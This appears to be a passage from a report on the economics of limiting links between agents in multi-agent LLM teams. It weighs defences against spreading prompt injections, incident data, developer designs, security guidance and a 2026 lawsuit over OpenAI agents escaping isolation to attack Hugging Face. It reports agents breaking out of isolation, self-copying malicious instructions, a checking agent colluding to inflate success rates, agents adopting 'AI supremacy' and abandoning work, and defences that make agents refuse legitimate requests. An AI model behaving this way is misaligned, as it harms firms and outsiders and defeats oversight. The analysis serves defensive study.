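If removing links did not lower accuracy, the saving in model use would justify the limits even if no error or attack ever occurred. Early evidence suggested that accuracy would hold. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024), six GPT-3.5 agents debated maths problems in a complete graph and in a ring. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both graphs scored 84.5 per cent, and the ring used 43.6 per cent fewer input tokens. On algebra problems, the ring scored 66.0 per cent and the complete graph 64.0, and the ring used 41.5 per cent fewer input tokens. Each comparison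 used only 100 problems, so the two-point gap amounts to two problems.

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) reports a small loss in a similar comparison, which also used six GPT-3.5 agents. The agents answered 300 questions from each of three sets covering maths, logic and common sense. The table averages the results over the three sets.

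| Design | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question (thousands) | Time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Six answers and a vote, no messages | 77.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Fixed ring | 78.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Complete graph | 80.8 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Adaptive sparse links | 82.7 | 4.4 | 9.8 |

The ring was two percentage points less accurate than the complete graph, twice the loss assumed in the example. Neither study is large enough to tell a two-point loss from no loss. If about 82 per cent of jobs succeed, a firm would need roughly 12,000 separate jobs on each graph for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error. That is more than a month's work in the example, though running the same jobs on both graphs should reduce the number needed.

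The accuracy a firm loses by cutting links may also depend on how hard the work is. Li and colleagues gave an agent between two and five answers from other agents and varied how many were right. Seeing more answers helped the agent on easier questions, where most of the answers were right, but misled it on harder ones, where most were wrong. They tested this on only three questions, but the result suggests that a firm with mostly routine jobs could lose more accuracy than one with difficult jobs.

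Gou and Liu's adaptive method, DySCo, avoided the loss by choosing the links between agents again in each round. Each agent receives messages from the two agents with the highest scores. The score combines past reliability, stated confidence, disagreement with the recipient and relevance to the task, then subtracts the cost of reading the message. DySCo also stops once the agents agree, and gives more reliable agents more weight in the final vote. Part of its saving comes from compressing messages. Without compression, it used 82.2 per cent more tokens on the maths questions and was 0.2 points more accurate.

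These results do not show that adaptive links keep attacks from spreading. An agent that makes a new choice of two colleagues in each of three rounds could hear from all five, so the network may be sparse in each round but complete over the whole discussion. The scoring could favour an attacker, since the misleading agent in the AIME tests by Lee and colleagues claimed complete confidence. Gou and Liu warn that their method can amplify overconfident errors and is better suited to tasks where agents can check answers than to open-ended ones.

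A firm may not need such an elaborate method to save money. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) linked each of eight GPT-4o-mini agents to two others, chosen at random each round. Over five sets of questions, these teams scored 76.9 per cent, against 76.3 for both a fixed ring and a method that learns which links to keep. Stopping after three rounds instead of 14 cut token use by 78 per cent, with accuracy at 77.3 per cent. Results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, but with GPT-4.1, stopping early lowered the maths score from 96.0 to 91.3 per cent.

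A firm should therefore measure the saving from removing links against a team that already stops its debates at a sensible point. In Gou and Liu's tests, where debates lasted at most three rounds, the ring used about 10,000 fewer tokens per question than the complete graph. At about $5 per million tokens, that difference would produce the example's $500 saving over 10,000 jobs. If each job is worth $20, the $500 covers a loss of only a quarter of a percentage point. It would cover the whole one-point loss if each job were worth less than $5.

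### When agents become less cooperative

Defences that keep every communication link can also make a team less useful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) measured this effect for defences against malicious instructions that spread through several agents. It tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which give agents false memories of having handled malicious messages safely.

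The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents collaborate less well. A firm can't count worse collaboration directly as lost output, because an agent that refuses another agent's request may still finish the job another way.

Suppose, however, that one job in 20 depends on an agent accepting a legitimate request, and that a warning makes agents refuse a quarter of these requests. Then 1.25 per cent of all jobs would fail, at a cost of $2,500 a month, which is more than the $1,500 net cost of removing links. If only one job in 200 depended on such a request, the cost would be $250 a month. Before treating a warning as the cheaper option, the firm should run the warned agents on ordinary jobs and count the legitimate requests they refuse.

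### Scoring, isolating and filtering

Three other defences leave the links in place until something looks wrong, or let the messages through but reduce their influence.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each agent a score that determined how much its answer counted. After each question, a judge model rated the team's answer and each agent's contribution to it. The scores then changed according to

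new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward),

where the reward is positive for a good team answer and negative for a bad one. In teams of two honest agents and three hostile ones, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.5 percentage points to 75.5 per cent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B and random links. The gain was 20 points with Llama 3.2 in a chain ordered by score. The scores did not always help, and simple majority voting did better in some of the maths tests.

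The method depends on a capable judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 as judge cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a strong enough judge might do better to give that judge the task directly. The method also takes time to learn how credible each agent is, so if the filings agent has been reliable for months, it will still have a high score on the day it reads a poisoned document.

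Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a detector on records of attacked teams. After each round, the detector flags suspect agents based on what each agent wrote and to whom. It removes only the suspect agents' outgoing links for the next round. The table shows the percentage of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of a prompt injection attack, averaged over five models.

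| Questions | Graph | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Chain | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Common sense | Random | 53.9 | 29.4 |
| General knowledge | Chain | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| General knowledge | Random | 42.9 | 14.5 |

Without the detector, the chain limited the damage slightly better than the random graphs, which generally had more links. With the detector, it had no clear advantage. A firm that installed such a detector might therefore get little further protection from a sparse topology against this attack. (About a quarter of the agents were already wrong on the common-sense questions before any discussion, so the detector removed most of the spread.)

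The detector was less reliable against attacks through tools. For teams based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it made the results worse in all four graphs tested. In the chain, for example, the share of compromised agents rose from 20.8 to 29.2 per cent. The detector can also act only after an agent has been compromised, which may be too late if that agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. If it wrongly isolates a healthy agent during ordinary operation, it breaks a working link.

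Filtering incoming messages avoids isolating any agent. In Yu, Jia and colleagues' *MPAS* (2026), agents write, read and revise at the same time instead of taking turns. One version has each agent assess the messages it receives and keep only the helpful ones. The researchers tested this version on six sets of questions, with three honest agents and three controlled by an attacker. In the table, a poisoning attack occurs while the system is learning its topology, and a backdoor attack occurs after the topology is fixed.

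| How agents handle messages | No attack (%) | Poisoning (%) | Backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 88.2 | 85.6 | 83.3 |
| Keep reliable messages | 88.0 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| Focus on relevant information | 89.5 | 85.2 | 80.1 |

On average across the six sets, filtering for reliability gained about two points under attack and lost 0.2 without one, a loss small enough to be chance. Focusing on relevance gave the best results without an attack and the worst under a backdoor attack, so a firm that tuned its agents only on clean work would choose the least robust version. The reliability filter also depends on agents recognising bad messages, and copies of one model may all accept the same mistake.

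The next table estimates what each measure would cost in the example. The false-alarm rate and the prices of model calls are assumptions.

| Measure | Source of the cost | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse links | One-point loss of success, minus $500 saved | $1,500 |
| Credibility scores | Two judge calls per job at 2 cents each | $400 |
| G-Safeguard | Isolates a healthy agent in 1 per cent of jobs, half of which fail | $1,000 |
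| MPAS reliability filter | Loss of 0.2 points, plus 12 extra calls per job at half a cent each | $1,000 |

All three substitutes are cheaper than sparse links here, but the order could easily change. If false alarms affected 2 per cent of jobs, G-Safeguard would cost $2,000. If sparse links caused no loss of accuracy, they would save $500 and be by far the cheapest option.

A firm can also reduce the cost of monitoring by concentrating on the most dangerous links, which is the aim of *MESA* (2026). Authenticating senders is not enough because, as the study points out, it cannot show whether a sender has been compromised or is telling the truth.

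### How often incidents occur

The frequency of incidents is the least certain input. Public records show what kinds of failure have become public, but not how many teams of agents were running at the time, so a firm cannot calculate a monthly rate from them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* and caution against using them to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that existing databases capture mostly dramatic public failures and miss the subtler ones that firms discover internally.

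The share of incidents that involve spread is also unclear. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues about 200 incidents and demonstrations but lists only eight under multi-agent systems. *The CASE Framework* (2026) places 7 of 62 documented failures in a category that includes hostile instructions relayed between agents. That category also includes a backlog of confirmation requests, which sparse links would not prevent. By contrast, *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) found that 34 per cent of 150 production incidents involved a failure in one component that grew as it passed through others. Those components included search and other tools as well as agents, which probably explains much of the difference.

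Attacks may be a smaller part of the problem than the research suggests. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, but only 2 of the 72 incidents from real use, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. A firm that bases its estimate on published attacks could therefore expect too many hostile instructions and too few ordinary mistakes. The evidence that sparse links keep ordinary mistakes from spreading is weaker, because researchers planted the error in most tests.

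A firm can't quickly learn from its own history whether incidents are frequent enough to justify the protection. If a team has run for 12 months without an incident, and incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25 a month at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is eight times the break-even rate in the example. Ruling out a rate of 0.03 a month would take about 100 months without an incident, or five months without an incident at each of 20 similar teams.

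The loss per incident is easier to estimate because it depends partly on how long an error goes unnoticed. *Compound AI System Reliability* reports an average of 4.2 days to detect failures that produced normal-looking output, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The firm in the example completes about 1,400 jobs in 4.2 days, so an error that spoiled all of them would cost $28,000 in lost work. An error noticed within 12 minutes would spoil about three jobs, worth $60. The $50,000 figure therefore assumes further damage, such as compensation to customers. Faster detection would reduce the loss from each incident, and so the amount the limits could save.

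### How far the answer moves

The next table uses different inputs from the original example. It shows how often incidents would have to occur, before any other protection reduces them, for the limits to break even.

| Change to the example | Incidents needed per month | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 33 months |
| No loss of accuracy | None | – |
| Two-point loss of accuracy | 0.07 | 14 months |
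| No saving in model use | 0.04 | 25 months |
| Limits contain only half of incidents | 0.06 | 17 months |
| Each incident costs $500,000 | 0.003 | 28 years |
| Each incident costs $5,000 | 0.3 | 3 months |
| Two-point loss, and a cheaper measure stops 90 per cent of incidents | 0.7 | 6 weeks |

The saving in model use hardly matters at $20 a job. The cost of an incident and the strength of the other defences can each change the answer tenfold, and the frequency of incidents could be anywhere in the range. The loss of accuracy is the most useful input to measure first, because the firm can measure it in a month or two without waiting for an incident. If there is no loss from either poorer work or missing messages, the firm can keep the limits without knowing how often incidents occur. If the loss is two points or more, the firm would need good evidence of frequent or very expensive incidents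 that cheaper measures do not stop to justify keeping the limits.

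## Whether firms would keep the limits for commercial reasons

If limits on communication pay for themselves, firms might keep them without any law requiring it, and people outside those firms would get some protection as a side effect. This argument depends on four claims:

1. The limits reduce failures in real use.
2. The firm bears enough of the loss from those failures to want to prevent them.
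3. Competitors without limits do not win the market first.
4. The limits that pay for themselves also make it harder for a group of agents to develop a shared aim that nobody gave it.

Experiments partly support the claim that limits reduce failures. Sparse links often slowed the spread of planted falsehoods and self-copying instructions. But they did little against harmful requests split into steps, and they made lost messages more damaging. Most of these experiments used small teams and planted errors, so the benefit in real use could be smaller. The other three claims depend on what firms do and who pays when something goes wrong.

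### What developers of agents do

Three companies that build agents have described systems in which most agents do not talk to each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents to search in parallel and combines what they find. The subagents cannot coordinate with each other, and the lead agent cannot redirect them while they work. Anthropic says it set these limits to make coordination simpler. In early versions, agents distracted each other with too many updates.

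With this design, a team outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. The company did not report a comparison with subagents that could talk to each other, so the result does not show how the lack of such communication affected performance.

The code editor company Cursor began with a much more open design. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal status that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. A lock stopped two agents from editing the file at once, but agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. When Cursor replaced the lock with a simpler mechanism, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

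Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without contacting other workers. This let the company run hundreds of agents on one project. But all the workers save their changes to the same copy of the code. If 300 workers can read one another's changes, the shared code indirectly connects 44,850 pairs of workers. Cursor also dropped an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, because it held up the work more than it helped.

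Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a similar approach at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. When several agents write code in parallel, each makes small decisions about style and unusual cases, and these decisions may conflict. Cognition therefore usually lets one agent write while others search, advise or review. For larger jobs, a manager divides the work among child agents and combines the results. Yan calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

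| Company | Main limit | Reason given | Contact that remains or is planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subagents report only to a lead agent | Simpler coordination | Expects a looser design to become worthwhile |
| Cursor | Workers do not coordinate with each other | Equal agents blocked each other and avoided hard tasks | Workers share one copy of the code |
| Cognition | Usually one agent writes; a manager directs child agents | Conflicting decisions and quality | Working to get child agents to pass on more messages |

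None of the three companies says it keeps agents apart to protect against attacks. Anthropic comes closest, listing the spread of errors among the difficulties of letting agents work more freely. But it expected the performance gains to justify the added complexity as models took on longer and more complex tasks.

These limits therefore depend largely on how badly current models coordinate. Yan writes that child agents do not pass on messages for other agents by default, because their training never required it. Cognition is working to change this and expects the next generation of models to help. A link that is useless today could then become worth adding, and a firm that added it would lose whatever protection it had gained from not having the link.

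Limits that exist to save money are just as fragile. Anthropic found that its teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so they made commercial sense only for valuable tasks. If the price of tokens fell by 90 per cent, a firm could send ten times as many messages for the same money. Saving money can even be a reason to add a link between agents. Cognition lets a cheaper model consult a more expensive one when it gets stuck, and found it simplest to send the expensive model everything the cheaper one had seen.

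One of Cognition's limits may last longer because it improves the work. A separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each submitted set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan reports that the review works best when the reviewer starts without Devin's instructions and history. The reviewer then has to reason from the code itself and has less text to distract it. Cheaper tokens would not remove that advantage, though models that handle long texts better might reduce it.

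These accounts come from companies that sell agents, and each describes a design the company considers a success. They are not a survey of ordinary firms, but they do show that developers can have good commercial reasons to restrict contact even when they aren't thinking about security.

### What security guidance recommends

Security bodies recommend separating agents for a different reason, to contain an attack or a malfunction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a customer support system in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component supplied by another company. Because the firm has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

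The agencies advise firms to use separate agents for different functions, apply strict controls where one agent hands work to another, and put high-risk agents in separate domains. They also recommend regularly testing whether agents can get around communication barriers. Until security practices mature, they want firms to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. A firm that followed this advice would sometimes keep limits that cost more than they saved.

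The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, takes a similar position. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threats from an earlier document, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, to teams of agents. In that document, OWASP advises firms to limit communication according to each agent's role and to divide the topology into segments. OWASP (2025) includes insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade through automated systems in its list of the ten main risks for agents.

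Some of this advice can add links between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that redundant agents check each other's outputs, and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. OWASP likewise asks for approval by more than one agent before critical decisions. A firm can avoid some of the extra contact by sending each approving agent the same request and having ordinary software count the votes, so that the approvers don't need to talk to one another.

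Both sets of advice are voluntary, but they could affect a firm's income. The agencies wrote theirs partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and suggest that buyers consult it when choosing agents. If a large customer made separation a condition of its contract, a supplier would have a commercial reason to keep the limits even if it had never had an incident. That reason would remain when tokens became cheaper, but only as long as the customer kept checking.

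### When other companies bear the loss

A firm is likely to allow too much communication among its agents if most of the damage falls on others. A self-copying instruction could spread outside the firm through an email, a published document or a shared service. According to SC Media, OWASP lists spreading from one customer's system to another as one sign of a cascading failure.

In the earlier example, limits cost a firm $1,500 a month after savings, and each incident they contained saved it $50,000. Suppose that, without the limits, a self-copying instruction would also spread to other companies, with each affected company passing it to 0.8 others on average. One incident would then affect four other companies in total (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on). Suppose each of them also loses $50,000, and the limits prevent one such incident every 100 months.

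| | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the limits to the firm | $1,500 |
| Loss avoided by the firm | $500 |
| Loss avoided by other companies | $2,000 |

The limits cost the firm $1,500 a month and prevent $2,500 of damage, but $2,000 of that damage would fall on other companies, so the firm loses $1,000 a month by keeping them. It would break even only if it expected to pay half of the other companies' losses without the limits. Whether it expects to pay depends on whether anyone can trace the damage back to it. If investigators could trace only one incident in five, even full compensation in those cases would cover only 20 per cent of the losses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misbehaviour which spreads from agent to agent is hard to attribute.

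Limits on communication between the firm's agents also protect outsiders only if a malicious instruction has to pass through the team before it can leave the firm. Suppose the financial team's news agent reads articles and only the editing agent can publish. If the agents are linked in a chain, an instruction in an article would have to pass through every agent between those two. But if the news agent can also answer email, it can send the instruction out directly, and removing links between the six agents will not help. To protect other companies, the firm would have to limit what the news agent can send, which would do little to protect its own reports.

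### California's case against OpenAI

Liability can make a firm pay for damage that it would otherwise leave to others. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked together even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety.

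California also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would continue to share information with the attorney general and support strong safety standards for the whole industry. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they should not have. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

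The state relies on two laws. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, so it is especially suited to cases of damage to outsiders. According to IBTimes UK, the state contends that the risks of unsafe tests to companies, public bodies and people online outweigh any benefit to society.

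The fixed penalties alone might not change a large company's behaviour. IBTimes UK reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct.

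An order to change how OpenAI works could matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the company to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. A company competing to release better models could lose far more from a halt in testing than from a $400,000 fine.

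Even before any ruling, the case weakens the idea that firms will protect others out of self-interest. KPBS reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But the case concerns experimental models at a leading laboratory, and an ordinary business that buys finished agents may face different legal duties.

### Competitors, connected products and better models

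A competitor without limits would gain little in the earlier example. The firm earns $200,000 a month from 10,000 jobs, so limits that cost $1,500 a month take 0.75 per cent of its revenue. A rival could undercut its prices by about that much, which is unlikely to decide who wins the market. Cursor's first design also suggests that more contact between agents can be a commercial disadvantage, at least with the models available then.

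Pressure for speed does not always favour extra links either. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex queries by running subagents and their tools in parallel, without letting the subagents talk to each other. In Gou and Liu's debates, the complete graph took about twice as long as the ring. Pressure for speed does seem to discourage supervision, since a checker makes other agents wait. Cursor removed its quality-control agent for this reason. A firm that wants speed might therefore keep its sparse links but drop the checks that make them more effective.

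The advantage could shift if models learn to coordinate well. Anthropic's lead agent must wait for every subagent in a group, so one slow search can delay the whole system. A competitor whose agents could share discoveries as they worked might finish sooner and avoid duplicated effort. If that raised the success rate by five percentage points, the competitor would earn an extra $10,000 a month on the same 10,000 jobs, and the firm with limits would find it much harder to keep them. A rule binding all competitors could remove this pressure. But KPBS notes that the agreement on responsible development that the White House organised among major AI companies is not binding.

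For some products, contact between agents is what the customer wants. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, would lose most of what it offers if each agent were allowed only two contacts. Its operator would do better to filter posts, limit how often accounts can post or block copied messages. The operator also has little evidence of harm that would justify losing users, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found no message that clearly spread from agent to agent there.

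Moltbook also makes it harder for other firms to limit contact. If two companies each let one agent use the site, those agents can reach each other even though neither company has approved a link between them. A company may then limit contact among its own agents very well and still depend on how well Moltbook filters posts.

Better models also weaken the commercial case for limits. As the earlier calculation showed, if a more resistant model stops 90 per cent of incidents, the limits need ten times as many potential incidents to break even. The model's developer can supply that resistance to every customer at once, so firms don't have to redesign their teams of agents. This is a good outcome if the main danger is hostile instructions from outside. It is less reassuring about shared aims, because an agent trained to ignore outside instructions may still go along with another agent on its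 team.

### A guarded border around a fully connected team

The cheapest protection for a firm may be to separate only the agents that read outside material. The financial team could do this by giving its news agent a single link. The table extends the earlier comparison of topologies to ideas that start in one of the other agents, again with a 55 per cent chance of success per contact. The last two columns give the average number of further agents affected.

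| Topology | Links | Idea starts in the news agent | Idea starts in another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 15 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One link for the news agent, all others connected | 11 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Ring | 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A firm worried mainly about attacks through the news agent would have good reason to prefer the guarded border to the ring, since the border keeps five more links for useful work. But if an unintended aim arose in one of the other five agents, it would spread almost as far as in the complete graph. The 55 per cent rate comes from messages that researchers selected for their ability to spread, so the difference might be smaller for an aim that arose by chance.

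Security guidance can leave the same gap. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared OWASP's list of threats with research on groups of agents. They found that the list omitted agents that develop covert ways to coordinate, and only partly covered collusion and the gradual drift of a goal as agents delegate it. The 2026 government guidance goes further on drift by telling firms to compare agents' active objectives with approved ones. But a rule that separates agents by function still allows contact within each function, so hundreds of coding agents with the same role could all talk to each other.

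Some unintended aims could even make agents appear to perform well. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a checking agent that always accepts another agent's work because this keeps the team's recorded success rate high. The two agents need only the link the firm gave them for checking. A manager who relied on the success rate would see an improvement and have no commercial reason to cut the link. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, the agents that took up AI supremacy stopped doing their work, which a firm would probably notice.

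Sparse links can also make tasks more likely to drift as agents delegate them. In a long chain, each agent may change the task slightly before passing it on, until the last agent does something the first never intended. A direct link from the first agent to the last could prevent this, as could giving every agent the original instructions. A firm that wants protection from both drift and contagion therefore has to control what each link carries as well as how many links there are.

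Commercial and safety reasons coincide most clearly in two practices that developers already use. Cognition's reviewer starts without the writer's history, so the writer has less chance to persuade it before it examines the code. Cursor periodically starts its agents afresh to stop them from drifting or focusing too narrowly, which could also interrupt an aim that exists only in their conversations. Neither practice protects completely, because an agent can leave a persuasive comment in the code for a reviewer or a restarted agent to read.
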